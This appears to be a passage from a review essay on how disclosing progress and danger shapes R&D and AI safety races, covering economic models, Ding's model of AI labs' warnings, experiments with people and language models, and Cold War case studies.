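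Whether an announcement discourages the rival depends on the rival's own progress. Kocourek measures the difficulty of the research by αr/v, where α sets the cost of effort, r is the discount rate and v is the prize. If the difficulty is 0.2 and the firms can see each other's progress, a firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by 29 per cent when its rival makes one. But a firm that already has a breakthrough works 36 per cent harder when its rival draws level.

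A firm therefore gains from an announcement only if its rival is behind and likely to stay there. Announcing first also puts the firm at a lasting disadvantage. The rival never announces its own breakthrough afterwards, so only the rival knows when the two are level.

In Kocourek's numerical solutions, firms announce a breakthrough immediately if the difficulty is above about 0.17, because the rival will probably take a long time to catch up. If it is below about 0.11, they never announce it. Between those values, each firm would prefer the other to announce first, and they choose at random whether to announce.

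A larger prize makes firms more secretive in this model. Doubling the prize halves the difficulty, so firms that announce at once at a difficulty of 0.2 would say nothing if the prize were twice as large. Firms' expected payoffs are also higher when they can choose whether to announce than when they must announce, but only by around 1 per cent. These payoffs don't include any effect on the public.

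Drug firms show some sign of similar behaviour. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, finds that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a firm 13 per cent less likely to report its clinical trial results. This fits the prediction that firms stay silent once a rival has succeeded, but trial results reveal a drug's quality as well as a firm's progress, so firms may have other reasons to withhold them.

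### Showing that the goal is feasible

In Kocourek's model, firms know that the patent is attainable. If they had doubts, one firm's success would also encourage its rival by showing that success is possible. Ding cites two recent papers on whether firms would then disclose their progress. Kocourek and Kováč (2026), a later version of Kocourek's paper, examines when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) studies milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that one firm has widened its lead. It finds that firms disclose these milestones when the discouraging effect on rivals is stronger than the encouraging one.

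The balance can change over time. Suppose a first step takes a year on average if it is possible, and a rival starts out 80 per cent sure that it is. After one year without success, the rival's confidence falls to 60 per cent, and after two years to 35 per cent. If the step is possible, the rival has a one-in-two chance of winning the race while the firms are level, and a one-in-four chance once the other firm has completed the step. After one year, news of the other firm's success lowers the rival's estimate of its chances from 30 to 25 per cent. After two years, the same news raises it from 18 to 25 per cent. (These figures ignore what the rival might infer from the other firm's silence.)

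A firm that wants to discourage its rival should therefore announce an early success and hide a late one. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) reaches this conclusion for a two-stage race in which firms are unsure whether the project is feasible. Song and Zhao (2021), in *Dynamic R&D competition under uncertainty and strategic disclosure*, find a similar pattern when firms are rewarded for declaring each success. Firms disclose a first-stage solution if they find it early, withhold it if they find it later, and quit if they still have none after that.

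The organiser of a contest wants competitors to keep working, so its interest is the opposite of a competitor's. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models an organiser who sees when each of two competitors completes the first stage and decides when to tell the other. The paper shows that the organiser can do better by waiting before releasing the news. In the example above, the organiser would withhold the news after one year, when it would discourage the laggard, and release it after two, when the laggard might otherwise give up.

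If the organiser cannot see the competitors' progress, it can offer a prize for the first stage. A competitor then has a reason to reveal that it has finished the stage, and the others learn from the award that the stage is possible. Netflix, for example, offered its main prize for a 10 per cent improvement on its own algorithm, but also offered a progress prize with a threshold that began at 1 per cent.

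### Patenting or concealing a breakthrough

A patent reveals a breakthrough but lets its owner charge others to use it. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each can use an old technology or first search for a faster one. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and offer its rival a licence, or keep it secret.

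Suppose the old technology takes five years on average to produce the vaccine, while the new one takes two and a half years to discover and then one more year to produce the vaccine. If one firm has the new technology and its rival doesn't know this, the rival keeps looking for it. A rival that knows does best to fall back on the old technology, which gives it a 17 per cent chance of finishing first, compared with 14 per cent if it keeps looking for the new one.

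Disclosure therefore helps the rival use its time better, which weakens the owner's position in licence negotiations. The table shows the owner's expected payoff, calculated from Kim and Poggi's formulas, if each firm spends 1 a year and the rival has not yet made the discovery. The payoffs are for the case where a firm that makes the discovery independently can always keep using it, even if its rival holds the patent.

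| Prize | Patent and license | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 41.5 | 42.0 |

A licence brings the vaccine sooner, which saves the same amount in research costs whatever the prize. But the owner's loss in the negotiation grows with the prize, so a large enough prize makes secrecy more profitable than licensing. If one firm keeps the new technology secret, the vaccine takes about another ten months on average, compared with six if both firms have it.

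The result also depends on the legal protection for independent discoverers, known as a prior-use defence. If this defence is weak, a firm that hides its discovery risks losing the right to use it if its rival patents the same thing. Kim and Poggi find that in that case firms patent and license.

### Warnings about danger

Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* describes a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into computer systems. A public warning would help defenders protect themselves, so the laboratory has a reason to speak even if doing so helps its competitor. But the warning also hints at the laboratory's progress, because advanced laboratories find such dangers more often than others do.

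The rival can keep to its planned pace or accelerate. The confirmed danger discourages it from accelerating, because an accident would hurt the rival too, but the hint of progress has the opposite effect. This is because Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up and has more to gain from catching up if the other laboratory is advanced. If the lead were too large to close, news of progress would discourage the rival, as in the models of announced breakthroughs.

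Ding describes the situation with these quantities:

- q is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories.
- u is how sure the rival must be that a laboratory is advanced before it gains by accelerating.
- b is the laboratory's benefit from a warning. The cost of preparing one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C.
- K_H and K_L are the losses that an advanced and a less advanced laboratory suffer if the rival accelerates. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has more of a lead to lose.

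If q is no greater than u, a warning never makes the rival accelerate. If q is greater than u, the rival accelerates after a warning with probability

x = b / b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u),

up to a maximum of 1. The two kinds of laboratory report a share (b − K_H x)/C and (b − K_L x)/C of their findings.

Suppose that q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, b = 1.4 and C = 5. Then b† is 2.8, so half of all warnings lead the rival to accelerate. Advanced laboratories report 8 per cent of their dangerous findings and the others report 18 per cent. Advanced laboratories therefore issue only 40 per cent of the warnings, although they make 60 per cent of the findings. At that 40 per cent share, the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating.

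A more predictable response would not be stable. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report 28 per cent of their findings. Advanced laboratories would then issue 60 per cent of warnings, enough to make the rival want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, advanced laboratories would stop reporting, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

### Subsidies for warnings

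A government might want to pay laboratories to report more. If a subsidy raised b from 1.4 to 2.1 and the rival still accelerated after half of warnings, more of the advanced laboratories would issue warnings, and their share of all warnings would rise to 51 per cent. The rival would then want to accelerate after every warning. In equilibrium, it accelerates after 75 per cent of warnings, which deters enough advanced laboratories from reporting to keep their share at 40 per cent. The subsidy increases the number of warnings by half and more than doubles the number that lead the rival to accelerate.

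Someone who looked only at the published warnings would see no change in who was sending them. That share stays exactly constant because the model has a single rival with a known threshold. Ding finds that if rivals differ in how costly acceleration is for them, the share rises somewhat with the subsidy, as do warnings and pursuit.

To calculate the effect on safety, we use the figures from Ding's numerical illustration, in which a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. If we assume that an accident would mean a loss of 25 for the laboratory, better defences are worth 0.75 to it, and the rest of b is subsidy. The last column shows the average change in accident risk per dangerous finding, reported or not, compared with when nobody can send warnings.

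| Subsidy | Advanced laboratories report | Others report | Warnings that lead to pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10% | 27% | −0.124 |
| 0.30 | 6% | 14% | 38% | −0.135 |
| 0.65 | 8% | 18% | 50% | −0.120 |
| 1.35 | 12% | 27% | 75% | 0 |
| 2.05 | 16% | 36% | 100% | +0.240 |

A small subsidy makes the race slightly safer, but a large one makes it more dangerous than it would be without warnings. The best subsidy is smaller for laboratories that have more to lose from an accident, and can be zero.

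Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in Ding's model. The laboratory pays to prepare the warning and may lose part of its lead, and its only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It would not speak unless the benefit from better defences outweighed the danger from pursuit. (When b is no more than K_L, as in the first row, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody reports, because the rival would take any warning as a sign of an advanced laboratory. Ding argues that it is fragile, since less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from breaking the silence.)

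This guarantee fails if the laboratory gains from a warning in some other way, such as through publicity. It also fails if the warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also recommend a moderate subsidy for disclosure, but for another reason. In their model, firms compete to invest in the same project, and welfare is highest when the firms' disclosure policies differ as much as possible. A moderate subsidy encourages them to differ. Policies that promote disclosure by every firm can backfire.

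### Compulsory and confidential reports

When publication is compulsory, the laboratory cannot choose what to reveal, so the rival has no reason to discount a warning. In the example, 60 per cent of published findings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would accelerate after every finding, which would add 1 percentage point to the accident risk each time, even though defenders would hear about all the findings.

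A confidential channel to defenders avoids this problem if nothing leaks to the rival. Ding cites a 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for such a system for frontier AI. Suppose laboratories in the example with a subsidy of 0.65 can also report in confidence, but this reaches fewer defenders and lowers the accident risk by only 2 points. A public warning is then worth 0.25 more to a laboratory than a confidential one, so an advanced laboratory will speak publicly only if it expects to lose no more than that from pursuit. The rival can therefore accelerate after at most one public warning in eight.

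When pursuit falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent, advanced laboratories report 23 per cent of their findings and make about half of those reports in confidence. The other laboratories report 26 per cent, all in public. The accident risk falls by 0.57 points for each dangerous finding, compared with 0.12 points when every warning is public.

### The episodes of 2026

Ding introduces the theoretical model with Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026 that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. A week later, OpenAI expanded the trusted-access programme for cybersecurity that it had run since February. Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing".

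The sequence resembles the model, but it does not show that the warning made OpenAI hurry. Ding points out that public records do not show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule. Anthropic also published benchmark results, so competitors could learn about its progress without inferring it from the warning. OpenAI may have widened access to help defenders, which is different from speeding up its research. Altman's remark matters for Ding's guarantee because, if warnings are good marketing, laboratories may issue them even when the added danger from pursuit outweighs the benefit to defenders.

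Evidence of a response to progress is clearer in mathematics. OpenAI reports that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But it was responding to a rumour of success, not a safety warning, and it had no confirmed danger as a reason to hold back. The rumour could also have prompted the effort by suggesting that the problem was solvable.

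A better test would compare public warnings with confidential records of everything laboratories' safety tests found. Ding suggests that an outside evaluator could keep these records, and researchers should compare a rival's actions with the plans it had before the warning.

### Agreements to share

Competitors may agree to share information that none of them would reveal alone. In *Information sharing in contests*, Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015) study firms that decide in advance whether to share private information about how much they value winning. A firm that decides on its own always does better not to share. But if the prize has a separate value for each firm, an industry-wide agreement to share can be an equilibrium, and the firms then expect to put less effort into the contest.

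In the safety race of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams would also have a common interest if they chose an information policy before learning their capabilities. Their expected payoffs add up to (2 − e)s, where s is the winner's safety level, so both would prefer the policy that makes the winner safest. They would choose public information when μ = 1 and e = 0.5, and private information when μ = 4 and e = 1. They would still need a way to hold each other to the agreement once each had learned its own capability.

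In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager propose a pact in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard gives up a risky technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can receive this help.

Paying a laggard to stop racing may not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. Suppose a leader offers yearly payments to a laggard that is two years behind. If the laggard accepts and stops, in three years it will be five years behind and no longer a threat, so the leader will have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the laggard keeps up well enough to return to the race when the sharing stops, which gives the leader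 a reason to keep sharing.

In a high-stakes race, the pact works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard far behind cannot put enough pressure on the leader to make it share. One that is nearly level may have too good a chance of winning to accept the leader's offer.

Stafford and Trager find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. However, the leader needs discoveries that the laggard would value but could make only limited use of in the technology it has given up. Such discoveries may be hard to find in general-purpose technologies such as AI, where the same advance can improve both harmless and dangerous applications.

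## Do people and states behave as the models predict?

Researchers can measure how much contestants gamble in laboratory experiments and sports, but they rarely see how careful rivals are with a dangerous technology. The evidence on spread risk is therefore much better than the evidence on disaster risk.

### Gambling in laboratory contests

*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) studies a contest in which players choose only how much risk to take. Taking more risk makes a better performance possible but also makes failure more likely. Each contest had either two or eight players, and the winner was either the best performer or chosen by a lottery in which a better performance improved a player's chances. Subjects were especially prone to take more risk when the group was large and the best performer always won. This agrees with the theory, in which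 a wider spread of possible performances gives no advantage in itself between two equal contestants but helps in a larger group.

Competition can also lead people to take too much risk. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) ran a tournament in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Subjects took more risk when they had three rivals instead of one, and when they learned after each round how much the winner had ended up with.

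In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) tested Seel and Strack's contest, in which each player privately watches a random walk and decides when to stop it. The walk started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 four times a second, for at most 90 seconds. The player who stopped at the higher value won €1.50. The odds were slightly, moderately or extremely unfavourable. Subjects gambled in all three conditions and lost most when the odds were moderately unfavourable, as the theory predicts.

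But the same subjects also faced the random walk without an opponent, under payment rules that favoured stopping at once, and they gambled similarly. When the odds were extremely unfavourable, they were even less likely to stop immediately without a rival than with one. Embrey and colleagues did find signs that the contest itself gave subjects a reason to continue, but only when the odds were moderately unfavourable. Without such a comparison, researchers can therefore mistake a taste for gambling for an effect of competition.

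The theory also predicts that laggards gamble more than leaders. Embrey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that support this. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) gave one of two players a head start and let both choose between high and low risk. The laggards tended to choose high risk. In an investment game by Dijk and colleagues (2014), student laggards bought assets with a small chance of a large gain, while leaders bought assets with a small chance of a large loss.

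### Weightlifters and professional teams

Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so the records show the risk an athlete meant to take as well as the result. A heavier lift adds more to the athlete's score but is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Rankings change a lot during a competition, so they could compare the same athlete in different positions.

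Athletes in sixth place announce 1.8 kilograms more than they do in first place. This is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next, but only 1 to 1.5 per cent of the weight on the bar. Further down the ranking, athletes become more cautious again, and below 17th place they take no more risk than the leader. Genakos and Pagliero point out that catching up becomes less likely the lower an athlete ranks. The follower in *Hail Mary Pass* behaves similarly, taking risks while the leader is within reach and quitting when the gap becomes too wide.

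Weightlifters also perform worse when they are leading. The same athlete is at least 10 per cent more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. In the race models, news about the standings can change only what competitors choose to do, but it also seems to change how well these athletes perform.

Not every field study finds that laggards take more risk. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examines professional teams that start a two-stage tournament from unequal positions. Its data do not support the prediction that teams with "nothing to lose" take more risk in the final stage.

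### A safety race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the closest test of a safety race with people. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end received 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they tied.

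The two companies also earned a few points each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback if the maximum was 60 per cent.

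Only the winner faced this danger, or both companies if they tied. The loser kept its points from the rounds, however reckless either company had been. In Armstrong and colleagues' safety race, by contrast, a losing team still benefits if the winner is careful, unless e = 1. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people respond to that shared interest in safety.

The researchers derived a prediction by comparing four strategies. A company could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy its rival's last move. In equilibrium, both companies choose Unsafe in every round when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and then copy, so neither ever chooses Unsafe.

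The prediction changes because winning becomes too dangerous. When the risk of a setback is 90 per cent, two companies that always choose Unsafe expect only 6.8 points each. If one of them instead starts with Safe and then copies its rival, it stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points on average, with no risk of a setback. When the risk is 60 per cent, two companies that always choose Unsafe expect 27.2 points each, so neither would benefit from falling behind on purpose.

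Of the 471 people the researchers recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The results supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting data. Participants were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their willingness to take risks in a separate choice between gambles did not predict how they raced.

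The result at 90 per cent is weaker evidence against equilibrium theory than it seems, because players have more than four strategies. Suppose a company's rival starts with Safe and then copies the company's previous choice. The company can choose Unsafe in round 5, when the race may end before the rival can respond, and Safe in every other round. This earns it about 61 points on average, compared with 59 if it always chooses Safe. If both companies used the rival's strategy, each would therefore have a small incentive to choose Unsafe once, so the theory does not predict perfect safety.

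The higher rate of Unsafe choices at 10 per cent is also hard to interpret. The researchers added this condition later, and 69 per cent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent at the 60 per cent level and 43 per cent at the 90 per cent level. Participants made significantly more Unsafe choices at 10 per cent than at either higher level, but the differences were no longer significant when the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

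The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. When both companies had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent. This estimate is barely significant at the 5 per cent level, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. When participants had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that a larger lead raised their odds of choosing it again. In a simpler analysis that does not separate these situations, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly but not significantly more often, perhaps because choosing Unsafe is how a company gets ahead. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that participants who are behind take more risk.

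The rival's last move was a much better predictor. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. This fits the step-by-step cuts in precautions that Armstrong and colleagues imagine. But each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the figure does not measure how much one Unsafe choice causes the next.

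Every participant raced against a rival for the same prize. With no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone, we can't tell how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Embrey and colleagues showed that such a comparison can change how we interpret a contest experiment.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven AI language models, each playing the same race against itself, with the people in the original experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates were 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 per cent for three Gemini models.

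The table shows the percentage of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the four strategies | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
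| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices at those two levels were closer to the equilibrium than people's were.

Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. This is partly because the human games came from 340 different people, while each model's 60 records came from one system that received the same instructions each time. One person who played 60 times might also be fairly consistent.

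The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Similar average rates can hide such differences. For example, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move hardly helped to predict its choices.

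A model's behaviour also depends heavily on how the instructions describe its role. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test only for another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the race altered the model's choices when P meant Safe, but not when Q meant Safe.

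Two of the models also raced in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. These results do not isolate the effect of more rivals, because the payments in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with group size.

The study shows that an AI agent's choices in such a race can depend more on the model and its instructions than on the size of the risk, but it is not evidence of how people or AI companies would behave. Five of the seven models tested are small, fast versions, so their results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

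### Five historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model, the safety race with luck, using five episodes from the Cold War and the Second World War. They classify four by what the states knew and how far the laggard trailed a capable leader. They use the fifth, the Manhattan Project, to show what happens when a race becomes more decisive.

| Episode | What the states knew | Gap | Predicted risk |
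|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in the 1950s | The United States could not see Soviet strength | Large | High |
| Sputnik | The Soviet success was public | Small | High |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most nuclear arsenals were public | Large | Low |
| South Africa's bomb | The programme was secret | Small | Low |
| Manhattan Project | The United States did not know Germany's progress | – | Rising over time |

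In the model, a state that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it thinks it is weak. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and built up its arsenal quickly. In 1961, when it had 40 of these missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

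The United States built most of its missiles after that discovery and had over 1,000 by 1965, so a mistaken belief that it was behind cannot explain most of the build-up. The number of missiles also does not show how safely the country developed them. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races for a new technology from races to pile up existing weapons, and the years after 1961 look more like the second kind. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by backing up its claims, but those claims were false, so it could not have proved them.

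The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The United States had known about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority in the American programme until after Sputnik. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. This hurry fits the model's prediction that states take more risk when they know they are close.

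However, a failed satellite launch does not endanger both countries, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race probably carried less risk than many other technology races. The example also shows that conclusions depend heavily on how races are classified. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified intercontinental missile, so the launch gave the United States public evidence of Soviet missile technology. Yet the missile race counts as having private information and a large gap, while the satellite race counts as having public information and a small gap.

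**The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Countries without nuclear weapons can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers. Most of them, including technically capable ones such as Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this restraint to the publicly known gap, which would make a race futile. But treaty members also receive help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a country that tried to build a bomb would risk retaliation. Either of these could explain the restraint on its own.

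The model gives laggards no way to stay out of the race, so it does not predict that they will. In the version without luck, a laggard's safety level is never higher than 1 − e. If e is 0.9, even a laggard that is hopelessly far behind would accept at least a 90 per cent risk that winning would lead to disaster. The race is safe only because the careful leader wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's decision to build weapons to high enmity, but they have no measure of enmity apart from what states do, so they could explain any exception this way.

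From 1971, South Africa developed nuclear weapons and put secrecy ahead of speed. It had its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race, because South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were.

It is unclear which race South Africa's secrecy prevented. The United States and the Soviet Union had far larger nuclear arsenals, so the gap between South Africa and the leaders was large, and Emery-Xu and colleagues name no other country that would have raced against it. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa. South Africa also had another reason to keep its program secret, because discovery could have led to isolation or retaliation.

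**The Manhattan Project.** In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, which in their model usually leads to less safety. They note that scientists at first published their results openly and later hid them. In 1945, the United States went ahead with the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

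The timing is a weak test, because the war spread in the same years and made losing more dangerous. The article also gives inconsistent dates for the start of secrecy, about 1940 and as late as 1942. Secrecy doesn't show that the project's scientists were careless, and they investigated Teller's fear before the test and found the danger improbable.

Information about Germany probably mattered. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent, and competition with Germany cannot explain those risks.

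The five episodes illustrate the model but do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories, with only one episode for each combination of information and gap. The episodes also differ in technology, state and period, any of which could explain the outcome. The article does not measure how much safety any state gave up. It also mentions an anthrax leak from the Soviet biological weapons programme that killed people, but does not examine whether competition made the leak more likely.

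### Predictions without a direct test

The models' central claim about information is that a race can become safer or more dangerous when competitors learn one another's capabilities. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing the same safety race under private and public information. In the AI race experiment, both players started with equal capabilities and saw each other's moves, progress, earnings and setback risk. Eriksen and Kvaloy varied what players knew, but the players learned how well earlier winners had done, not how strong their current rivals were. Each player's gambles also endangered only that player's own results.

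There is also no direct test of the prediction that a race is safest when nobody knows any capability, even their own, or of how the winner's advantage and decisiveness affect how much shared danger people accept. In the AI race experiment, the prize was fixed and the company with more progress always won. Players also had no way to stop for good, so the experiment cannot show whether a visible stop would lead a rival to stop too.

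The models' prediction that competitors take the most risk when they are nearly level is an important part of the theory, but it remains untested even for races with public information. The published analysis of the AI race experiment tests whether players behave differently when they are ahead or behind, but not whether players in either position become less careful as the gap narrows.
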